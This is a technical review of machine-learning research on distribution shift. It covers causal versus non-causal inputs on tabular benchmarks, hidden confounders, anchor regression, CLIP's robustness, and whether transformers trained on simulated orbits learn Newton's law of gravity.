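Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, using every input gave the best accuracy in both kinds of environment, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than give everyone the most common answer.

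Causal inputs didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, models using all inputs lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than models using only causal inputs. Causal inputs had a clear advantage only in predicting deaths in hospital, because there the model made the same prediction for every patient.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give average accuracies for eight of these tasks:

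| Model and environment | Causal | Arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, familiar | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Boosted decision trees, new | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, familiar | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Neural network, new | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

Most of the improvement in new environments came from the arguably causal inputs. Adding the remaining inputs improved the trees by 0.3 points and worsened the neural network by 0.5, which are small differences given that the researchers chose the models' settings at random. The results are therefore strong evidence against discarding every input whose causal role is uncertain, but weaker evidence for adding inputs that are clearly not causes.

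Some evidence favours adding effects of the target as inputs. Nastl and Hardt had such (anti-causal) inputs for five tasks. Alone, these inputs predicted no better than a constant answer in familiar environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy there in all five tasks.

### Could the choice of causes explain the result?

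Nastl and Hardt expected that they had misclassified some inputs, so they removed each causal input in turn and, separately, added each remaining input to the arguably causal set. They also tested 500 random sets of inputs for each of 14 tasks. With one exception, none of the reduced sets clearly beat the full set in the new environment. Giving both answers equal weight when measuring accuracy didn't change the conclusion.

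The exception was ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the task is to predict whether a student solves a problem on the first attempt. Accuracy at new schools improved when the model's inputs left out the skill the problem tested, such as rounding. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this improvement is not evidence in favor of causal inputs. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training and test schools, and the model had probably learned too little about the skills that were common at the test schools.

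Automated methods did no better than the hand-picked lists. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, REx and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none beat a standard model that used the arguably causal inputs. The method of Peters and colleagues, which tests sets of inputs for invariance, was practical for six tasks. It rejected every set in four of them, and in the voting task it found no causes. For unemployment it selected two inputs, but one of them, whether the person had worked in the previous week, is a result of being unemployed rather than a cause.

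Reddy and colleagues tuned three methods on five tasks, with these results:

| Task | ERM, familiar | ERM, new | Group DRO, new | IRM, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 65.8% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 50.9% |
| Food stamps | 84.7% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 43.5% |
| Income | 82.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% |

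IRM's scores for food stamps, income and unemployment were identical across five random seeds, which suggests that it made the same prediction for everyone. On diabetes, its accuracy varied by about 32 points between seeds. These results mostly show that IRM failed to learn anything useful from the tables, and they don't measure how well a stable relation would have predicted.

### When a hidden confounder shifts

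Reddy and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to hidden confounders, unobserved causes that affect both the inputs and the target. State policy, for example, can affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If the confounder's distribution differs between environments, the relation between the observed inputs and the target can differ too, even though every mechanism stays the same. The stable relation includes the confounder, which is not among the model's inputs.

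They illustrate this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their equations, without the noise in Y, are

X = 0.3U + noise and Y = X − 2U.

Suppose X is the dose of a drug, U is how ill the patient is, and Y is a recovery score, each measured from its average. Sicker patients get higher doses and recover less well, but a higher dose helps anyone who takes it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all patients in the same hospital be equally ill, with U = −2 in the first hospital and U = 2 in the second. Let the noise in the dose have a variance of 0.64.

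Within each hospital, one more unit of the drug raises the score by 1. The average dose is −0.6 in the first hospital and 0.6 in the second, while the average scores are 3.4 and −3.4. In the pooled data, the covariance of dose and score is therefore

0.64 + 0.6 × (−3.4) = −1.4,

and the variance of the dose is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −1.4, as if the drug did harm.

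Now add a nurse's rating of how ill each patient is, equal to U plus noise with a variance of 1. The rating doesn't affect recovery, but it is a proxy for the confounder. The best prediction from the pooled data becomes 0.33 times the dose minus 1.44 times the rating, so the weight on the dose has the right sign again. These are the average squared errors in two new hospitals:

| Prediction | Hospital with U = 0 | Hospital with U = 4 |
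|---|---|---|
| Dose only, pooled slope of −1.4 | 3.7 | 29.9 |
| Dose only, true effect of +1 | 0 | 64 |
| Dose and nurse's rating | 2.4 | 4.4 |

Knowing the drug's true effect is essential for choosing a dose, but it is not enough to predict recovery when the severity of illness changes. In the hospital with the sickest patients, using the true effect alone gives the worst prediction, because the dose is not used as a sign of how ill they are.

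A hospital's average dose is another useful proxy. In this example, it equals 0.3U if there are enough patients, so in every hospital the recovery score equals the patient's dose minus 6.67 times the hospital's average dose. Reddy and colleagues found that such summaries recovered the right trend in their simulation, while IRM, REx and group DRO learned a reversed one. Computing the summaries requires data from the new environment, but no labels.

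It is harder to tell how much of the result on real tables this explains. Reddy and colleagues measure concept shift between environments by estimating how much information the environment gives about the target once the inputs are known. Their estimates are close to 2 bits for seven of the eight datasets, which can't be right because a yes-or-no target can carry at most 1 bit. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders. Its suggestions are plausible, but they don't show that these confounders caused the shifts.

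Their main theorem has a gap as well. It concludes that a model should learn relations specific to each environment. Write I(A;B) for the information that A and B share, F for the model's features and E for the environment. When the inputs cause the target, the proof assumes that

I(F;E|Y) ≥ I(F;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|F).

But I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|F) always equals I(F;E) − I(F;E|Y). The first assumption makes this difference at most zero and the second makes it at least zero, so the theorem covers only the case where it equals zero. The dose example doesn't depend on the theorem and is enough to show that proxies can help.

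### How large a shift has to be

As in the river example, ignoring unstable inputs can cost more than it saves even without hidden confounders. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work this out for a simplified model of skin cancer. Genetic risk (X₁) and sun exposure (X₂) cause the disease (Y), which causes two symptoms (X₃ and X₄):

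Y = X₁ + X₂ + N, X₃ = Y + N₃, X₄ = Y + N₄.

Each noise term has a variance of 1. In a new population, the genetic risk and the sun exposure are both higher by t. The first symptom is also higher by t, for reasons unrelated to the disease. The second symptom depends on the disease as before.

Predicting from the two causes alone leaves an average squared error of 1, whatever t is. Adding the stable symptom reduces this to 1/2. With all four inputs, the best prediction in the original population is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, which has an error of 1/3 there. In the new population, the unrelated rise in the first symptom moves this prediction by t/3, so the error is

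1/3 + t²/9.

Using all the inputs is therefore best until t reaches √1.5, or about 1.22 times the standard deviation of the symptom's noise. It still predicts better than using the two causes alone until t reaches √6, or about 2.45. Its error grows without limit as the shift grows, as the worst-case theory predicts.

A search may not find all the stable inputs. If the training populations differ only in genetic risk, the method of Peters and colleagues can identify only that cause. A prediction from genetic risk alone doesn't account for the change in sun exposure. Its error is 2 + t², which is larger at every t than the error from using all the inputs.

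Kostin and colleagues then ask how much a few labelled examples from the new population would help. If two candidate predictors differ in their error there by Δ, reliably choosing the better one takes a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ, and they prove that no method can do it with far fewer. At t = 3, the predictor with the stable symptom has an error 0.83 lower than the one with all inputs. At t = 1.3 the difference is only 0.021, so choosing takes about 40 times as many examples, but a wrong choice would raise the error by only that amount.

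Having a good stable predictor among the candidates can greatly reduce the number of examples needed from the new population. A linear model with d inputs, trained only on the new population, needs about d/ε examples to come within ε of the best possible error. If the good candidates are far enough from the bad ones, the number needed grows roughly with d and does not depend on ε. For 20 inputs and ε = 0.01, that means perhaps tens or hundreds of examples instead of thousands.

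The developer still needs enough original data to estimate the candidates, because even a perfectly stable relation can predict badly if it is estimated from too small a sample. With n examples from the original populations, estimation adds an error of up to a multiple of √(d/n), and the multiple grows if the new population has many inputs that were rare in the original ones.

In simulations of the skin cancer model, the procedure did worse than the stable predictor at medium shifts when it had only four labelled examples. Causal knowledge reduced these errors by shortening the list of candidates. With eight examples, the procedure came much closer to the stable predictor's results. At large shifts, it found the stable predictor even without causal knowledge, when its candidates were all possible sets of inputs. Kostin and colleagues also tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine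 others. No set of genes passed the invariance test, which they attribute to the many unobserved variables in the cell, so they had to use all 512 sets as candidates.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression is a compromise for shifts of limited size. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters published the method in 2021. It uses an observed variable, such as the region or the year, that accounts for differences in the data. This variable is called the anchor, and in the simplest case it is the environment.

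Let r be the gap between the target and a linear prediction, and let r̄ be the average gap in an example's environment. Anchor regression chooses the weights that minimise

average of (r − r̄)² + γ · average of r̄².

The first term measures errors within environments, and the second measures how far the predictions are off for whole environments. The developer sets γ:

- At γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary regression on all the inputs.
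- As γ grows without limit, the method accepts only predictions whose average error is as close to zero as possible in every environment. This is instrumental variable regression, a standard method in economics. It recovers the causal effects, even with a hidden confounder, if the anchor affects the target only through the inputs and varies them in enough different ways.

The second condition fails in the drug example, because the hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, and this affects recovery directly.

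For values of γ above 1, the method minimises the worst error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the training data, provided that the relations are linear and the shifts go in the same directions. In the skin cancer model, suppose there are two equally large training regions that differ only in the first symptom, which is 1 unit too high in one and 1 unit too low in the other. The weight on this symptom is then 1/(3 + 2γ), and these are the errors in a new region where only this symptom shifts:

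| Shift in the first symptom | γ = 1 | γ = 4 | γ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

With γ = 4, the model keeps a small weight of 0.09 on the unstable symptom and does best when the shift is twice the size seen in training. As γ grows, that weight approaches zero, but the model still uses the stable symptom, so it predicts better than a model that uses only the causes. None of these settings protects against a shift in the stable symptom, because the training regions contain no example of such a shift.

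### Do the benchmarks test the worst case?

Models that use only stable relations may have done worse on these benchmarks because the shifts were mild. A model that uses a spurious correlation will do better if that correlation still holds in the test environment. The tuned results above fit this explanation, since ERM's accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 4.4 points in the new environments.

Results from other fields support the same conclusion. The TableShift study notes that accuracy in familiar environments strongly predicts accuracy in new ones for image classification, language modelling and question answering. If an important spurious correlation reversed in the new environments, the models that gained most accuracy from it in training should lose most there, and the link between the two accuracies should weaken or turn negative.

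How robust a method looks on a benchmark can depend on which environments the benchmark includes. For Colored MNIST, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding a second environment with a reversed link between colour and label brought the worst accuracy of standard methods much closer to their typical accuracy, while adding one where the link was merely weaker did not.

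Nastl and Hardt accept that their results don't contradict the theory. In their simulations, using all the inputs was best unless a strong shift affected only the effects of the target. They also point out that if environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier for one can be the best for all. This holds under pure covariate shift, and dropping inputs won't improve a model that already comes close to that classifier.

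Mild shifts explain why the extra inputs did no harm, but not why accuracy often fell further with the causal inputs alone. Part of the reason may be that many of the models given only causal inputs predicted the same answer for everyone, so their accuracy depended on how common that answer was. The lists of causes were probably also incomplete, and causal effects can differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. When causes are missing or their effects vary, the assumptions behind the worst-case guarantee fail, and they would also fail on a benchmark with larger shifts.

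The defence therefore limits the conclusion to shifts like those in the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that causal inputs would predict better on other real data. Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents should now supply real datasets on which causal inputs do predict better. They suggest looking at the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, and at a set of hospital records from before and after a change of computer system in 2008. Models trained on the raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change, while models that grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity stayed surprisingly accurate.

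In both cases, someone who knew the hospital could have identified which relation was likely to change. Knowing that a relation is likely to change is a better reason to remove or regroup an input than the fact that the input isn't a known cause. Without such knowledge, these results favour using all the inputs, or anchor regression if the developer can estimate how large the shifts will be.

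## What large and varied training data achieve on their own

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) may learn stable relations without a special method if the training data come from enough varied sources. A spurious relation that reverses between sources does little to reduce the average loss across all the data, while a stable relation reduces the loss in every source.

Suppose we pool two equally large photo collections. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 90% of the pictures in the first collection and 10% in the second. The animal's shape gives the right answer 80% of the time in both. A rule that uses only the background is right 50% of the time in the pool, which is no better than guessing, so ERM learns to use the shape.

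With more sources, let w_k be the share of the pool that comes from source k, and a_k the share of its pictures in which the background matches the label. The reliability of the background in the pool is

ā = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K.

This average doesn't have to be exactly 50% for the shape to decide the answer. The shape only has to be more reliable in the pool than the background. If the first collection supplies three quarters of the pool, ā is 70%, and the best model gives the background some weight. But when the shape suggests a cow and the background a camel, that model still gives "cow" a probability of 63%. Several unstable clues together can still outweigh the shape. If two independent clues are each right 70% of the time and both suggest a camel, the probability of "cow" falls to 42%.

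The argument also assumes that the model can't tell the collections apart. If it can, it may predict from the background in the first and reverse that prediction in the second. This rule is right 90% of the time in both, which is better than using the shape, but it may fail in a third collection. Liu and He's networks could identify the source of most web images, so large models could probably learn such rules.

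### Does a larger shift help?

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) argue that large differences between training environments bring any learner, including ERM, closer to invariant prediction. They suggest that this explains ERM's good results on DomainBed.

One of Zheng and Teng's examples has the same form as the river regression. The noise in the river's level has variance 1 in every environment, and the noise in the gauge has a variance c that differs between environments. If c̄ is the average of c, ERM on the pooled data gives the rainfall a weight of c̄/(1 + c̄) and the gauge a weight of 1/(1 + c̄). They compared three environments, where c was 1, 2 and 3, with thirty, where c ran from 1 to 30. The weight on the gauge is 0.33 with three environments and 0.06 with thirty, so the second model is much closer to the stable relation. But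 thirty identical environments with c = 15.5 would give the same weights, so the model improved because the gauges were noisier on average, not because the environments varied.

Their Colored MNIST experiment has the same problem. As in the original test of IRM, the colour matches the label only 10% of the time in the unseen environment.

| Colour matches the label in training | ERM, first training environment | ERM, unseen environment | IRM, unseen environment |
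|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 83.6% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| 90% and 50% | 76.3% | 49.5% | 57.4% |

ERM did much better in the unseen environment when the training environments differed more. However, the larger difference also lowered the reliability of colour in the pooled training data from 85% to 70%, below the digit's 75%. ERM ignores which environment an example came from, so two environments where colour was 70% reliable would give it the same pool. IRM, which compares environments, gained more. Even with the larger difference, ERM still relied on colour. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 43.6% when Zheng and Teng swapped the colours in test images from the first environment.

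Their main theorem concerns E environments, each with its own correct labelling function. Let α be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between any two environments. If α is at most ln((E − 1)/2), the theorem gives an upper bound on the share of environments in which a model's predictions differ from the correct function by some small amount or more. With probability at least 1 − δ, that share is at most

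1 − (α + ln 2)/ln(E − 1) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2E)).

With 101 environments and δ = 0.05, the bound is 75% for α = 1 and 32% for α = 3. A second theorem gives a similar bound for noisy yes-or-no labels.

The theorem is too strong as stated. It covers any model, including one that ignores the data and is wrong in every environment. Since α is only an upper limit, environments that hardly differ also satisfy the condition for α = 3. The theorem builds on Fano's lemma, which gives a minimum error of 1 − (α + ln 2)/ln(E − 1). A larger α lowers this minimum, which allows good predictions but doesn't guarantee them.

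Zheng and Teng also prove that ERM finds an invariant predictor if the causal relation is linear and the same everywhere, the inputs include all the causes, and there are no hidden confounders. The proof assumes the inputs carry no information beyond the causes, so it doesn't apply when they include an effect such as the gauge reading. Zheng and Teng accept that few real datasets meet their conditions.

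A larger sample can help too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that on another version of Colored MNIST, ERM's accuracy after the shift rose from 69.0% with 500 examples to 90.0% with 2,000. A model trained on grey images scored 82.0% and 93.0% at the same sample sizes, so the gap between the two models shrank from 13 points to 3.

### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data as well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one, after applying the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. On many shifts the points lay close to a line:

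Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy).

For example, with a = −0.5 and b = 1, a model with 80% accuracy on familiar data gets 63% on shifted data, and one with 95% gets 87%.

The linear fit was nearly perfect for the rebuilt ImageNet test set (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect line) and for satellite images from later years (0.984). For new camera-trap locations, it was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.54 for models trained from scratch. Training for longer, changing the settings or adding data from the same distribution generally moved a model along the same line. More of the same data therefore helps under such shifts, but it doesn't make a model more robust than its accuracy on familiar data would predict.

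In other cases, accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital, where the stains and scanners differed. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Models that are more accurate on a benchmark can even be less accurate on other images. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) presents a set of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs on which this happens. For many standard models, accuracy on this set fell by about 20 points as accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%. The researchers selected the photographs for this property, so the result doesn't show that such reversals are common.

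Spurious correlations are one cause of such exceptions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), among models trained on Colored MNIST with some wrong labels, those that did better on familiar data did worse after the shift. The usual trend returned when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. This agrees with earlier evidence that a spurious feature does lasting harm when a model memorises the exceptions to it.

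A developer can partly check for this without labels from the new environment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, the share of inputs on which two networks agree follows nearly the same line, and when one relation is weak, so is the other. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that both relations become curved when there is a spurious correlation, and that agreement then lies above accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would be too optimistic.

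Language models that do better in domain also tend to do better out of domain. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes this trend before comparing results on different out-of-domain tests. Otherwise, two tests could seem to measure the same kind of robustness just because stronger models do better on both.

### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is the best-studied case of robustness from large and varied data. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. Most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, while CLIP lost about 6.

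Researchers measure this advantage as *effective robustness*, the accuracy a model has under a shift beyond what its familiar accuracy predicts. They fit a baseline β to models trained on ImageNet, and compute

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ImageNet accuracy).

If ImageNet models with 68% accuracy on photographs typically get 14% on sketches, a model that gets 68% on photographs and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 31 points.

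Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of images, their distribution, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its caption. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

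"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. It recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels, using the same images. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two models were about equally accurate under distribution shift, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP. Experiments with different prompts and with contrastive losses on ImageNet didn't explain CLIP's robustness either.

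They then trained a model on 15 million Flickr images without captions, and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under the shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. This is good evidence that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the distribution of its images. It doesn't show whether CLIP learned features that work in new conditions or had just been trained on pictures like those in the tests.

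### Removing the test conditions from the data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training data contain images similar to the test images. They combined ImageNet with about 200 million images from LAION. For each sketch in a test set, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet training image was. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would get about 14%.

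However, the procedure removed only close matches. It might delete a sketch of a dog that resembled a test picture but keep sketches of other animals. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that a training set cleaned in this way still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions.

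The 2024 study tried to remove the whole style. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used them to train and check classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, and kept only images that the classifiers were very sure about. They then trained CLIP on sets of about 57 million images:

| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
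| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

All three sets were the same size, so the difference comes from their content. Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them. The ratio was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding photographs did not close the gap. This overturns the 2023 study's main conclusion for renditions, because much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from training on images in that style.

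Training on photographs still helped with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. The model trained only on photographs also matched one trained on all of LAION in robustness to shifts between kinds of photographs, such as unusual viewpoints.

Variety can also help a model handle a new style of image. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on different mixtures of photographs, paintings, clip art and other styles, each with a similar number of images. They then tested whether it could name the objects in sketches.

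| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some wrong answer options | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not answer options | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

The other styles closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the tested objects. In the third row, extra data lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to link the sketch style with the objects it had seen sketched, a spurious correlation introduced by the new data. Variety also failed completely for very simple line drawings from the game Quick, Draw!, which shared few features with the other styles.

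Camera traps also remain difficult. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features to recognise animals in Beery and colleagues' pictures. Its accuracy was 60.2% at locations it had not been trained on, compared with 83.0% when it was trained on the target location. CLIP's features may include those needed to recognise the animals, but a classifier trained at a few locations can still rely on the wrong features.

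### A spurious relation that every source shares

Adding data doesn't remove a spurious relation that every source shares. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures in every collection, because farmers everywhere keep cows on grass. Then ā is also 95%, however many collections there are. If the shape predicts the animal correctly 80% of the time, even a perfect learner will follow the background when the two disagree.

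*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which shape predicted the label correctly about 85% of the time. The researchers raised the share of training examples in which colour matched the label from 50% to 98%, then reversed the relation between colour and label in the test data. At 98%, the test accuracy of a model trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) fell to 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%.

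Lopez-Paz warns that more data from one distribution may only reinforce its biases. Images from a million websites aren't independent if the sites' owners photograph animals in the same way. Defenders of scaling can accept this, because their argument is about variety rather than volume. They can collect the missing cases, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, but to do so the developer has to know which relation to break.

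Training a model on examples that break many types of spurious correlation may also help it with types missing from the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on questions where a spurious correlation is misleading. As the training set included more types of correlation, both models became more accurate on types it did not include. They also became less accurate on ordinary questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned new shortcuts, which may include avoiding the most obvious answer.

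Another objection is that new conditions keep arising, and even a highly varied dataset cannot include next year's events. Collecting more varied data makes unfamiliar conditions rarer, and Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that it also prepares a model for some of them. But their line drawings show that it helps little when a new condition shares few features with the old ones.

### Agents that look things up

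A model that meets a new condition can sometimes gather the information it lacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that some shifts require this. They define a *parameter coverage ceiling*. An input lies beyond this ceiling if no practical change to the model's parameters, using only the training data and the signals available while the model is in use, would bring the expected loss below a chosen limit.

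They name two kinds of input beyond the ceiling: those that need information the model never received, such as a private document or yesterday's news, and those that need exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers. An agent can search for the document or use a calculator. By their definition, an agent must also identify what is unfamiliar about the input, choose between several responses, check the result, and try again if the check fails.

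The argument about missing information is convincing because training data can't include facts that don't exist yet when training ends. The argument about computation is weaker because it relies partly on failures of earlier models and has no full proof. Wang and colleagues' formal result is that adding outside resources can only extend what a system can handle, which they describe as tautological by design. They also accept that training for robustness remains useful and that tools create new ways to fail.

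Looking things up can also help with relations that shift. In the earlier drug example, an agent could look up a new hospital's average dose instead of relying on the relation it learned elsewhere.

The agent must first detect that something has changed. A model may search for a word it doesn't recognise, but nothing obvious prompts a check when it confidently labels a cow on a beach as a camel. Signals such as low confidence or disagreement between repeated answers can miss an error caused by a strong spurious correlation. Wang and colleagues list better detection of unfamiliar inputs as an open research problem. They don't report an experiment comparing a complete agent of this kind with a fixed model under the same shifts.

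## Whether models trained on motion learn physical laws

Mechanics is a cleaner test of stable relations than photographs or web text. Researchers know the true relation in advance, it is the same in every environment, and a simulator can compute the right answer far outside the training range. For example, the gravitational force between a star of mass M and a planet of mass m at a distance r is

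F = G · M · m / r²,

where G is a constant. Orbits differ from one solar system to the next, but this law, which Isaac Newton discovered, applies to all of them.

In the 17th century, before Newton published his law of gravity, Johannes Kepler found that a planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions predicts its future ones very well, as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a spacecraft in orbit fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer predicts where it will go, but Newton's law still gives the gravitational force at every point. Newton's law is therefore invariant across more interventions than Kepler's ellipses, although both fit undisturbed orbits.

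### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. It predicted the planets' next positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² was above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

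Accurate positions don't reveal which relation the model learned, so the researchers tested how it extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. A model that represents masses, distances and velocities should easily learn other quantities that depend on them in a simple way. The test has six steps:

1. Describe each situation by its state in Newtonian mechanics, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
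2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the target is a different random weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the orbit model on each dataset.
4. Have all 100 copies make predictions for the same new orbits.
5. For each pair of orbits, measure how far apart the copies' predictions are on average.
6. Repeat this with a simple comparison model that receives the true state as its input, and check whether both models treat the same pairs as similar.

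The models trained on motion mostly didn't learn physical laws. The orbit model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict force. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to express the predicted forces in terms of the masses and the distance. Five samples of predictions produced five unrelated formulas, some of which didn't include the distance. A comparison model that was given the true state and averaged the two most similar labelled cases produced Newton's law all five times.

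The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but the five formulas more likely mean that no short formula fits its predictions. The researchers drew all five samples at random from one test set and used the same fine-tuned model for each, so the model's rule can't have changed between samples.

Two further checks weaken another possible objection, that orbits reveal little about a planet's mass. The planet's acceleration is F/m = G · M / r², so its own mass cancels out. The simulation also left out the pull between planets, and the stars were too heavy to move much, so the model could predict the orbits almost without representing the planets' masses. In the first check, the researchers gave the model two of the true forces in each test orbit when testing its force formulas, which is enough to work out the missing constant. In the second,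 they trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and it did about as badly. Its formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, although the force correctly grew with one of the masses and fell with distance.

They also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, labelled only "outcomes" in the prompt. In one prompt, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can multiply this by the squared distance, 728, to get a constant of 0.0212. Dividing that constant by the squared distance at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), which is 657, gives a predicted outcome of 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor, but much stronger models have since replaced all three.

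A model can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the state. The researchers ran a similar test on models that had learned to predict moves in Othello. When they fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, the models often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move. This still helped with other tasks. A transformer first trained on Othello games learned to tell which player had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

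### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the orbit model's failure in its design. One problem was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. The model started with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from data.

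It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained model's representation of each bin with a linear probe, a linear regression on a model's internal numbers, and got an R² of 0.86. In this representation, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. In a simpler experiment with waves, the unexplained share of the variation followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

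where V is the number of bins and D the number of training positions. Using ten times as many bins therefore takes about 14 times as much data for an equally good map, and in larger tests extra data helped less than this.

Giving the model continuous coordinates removes the need to learn the map, but small errors then accumulate because the model predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. Eventually the planet falls into the sun or flies away. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

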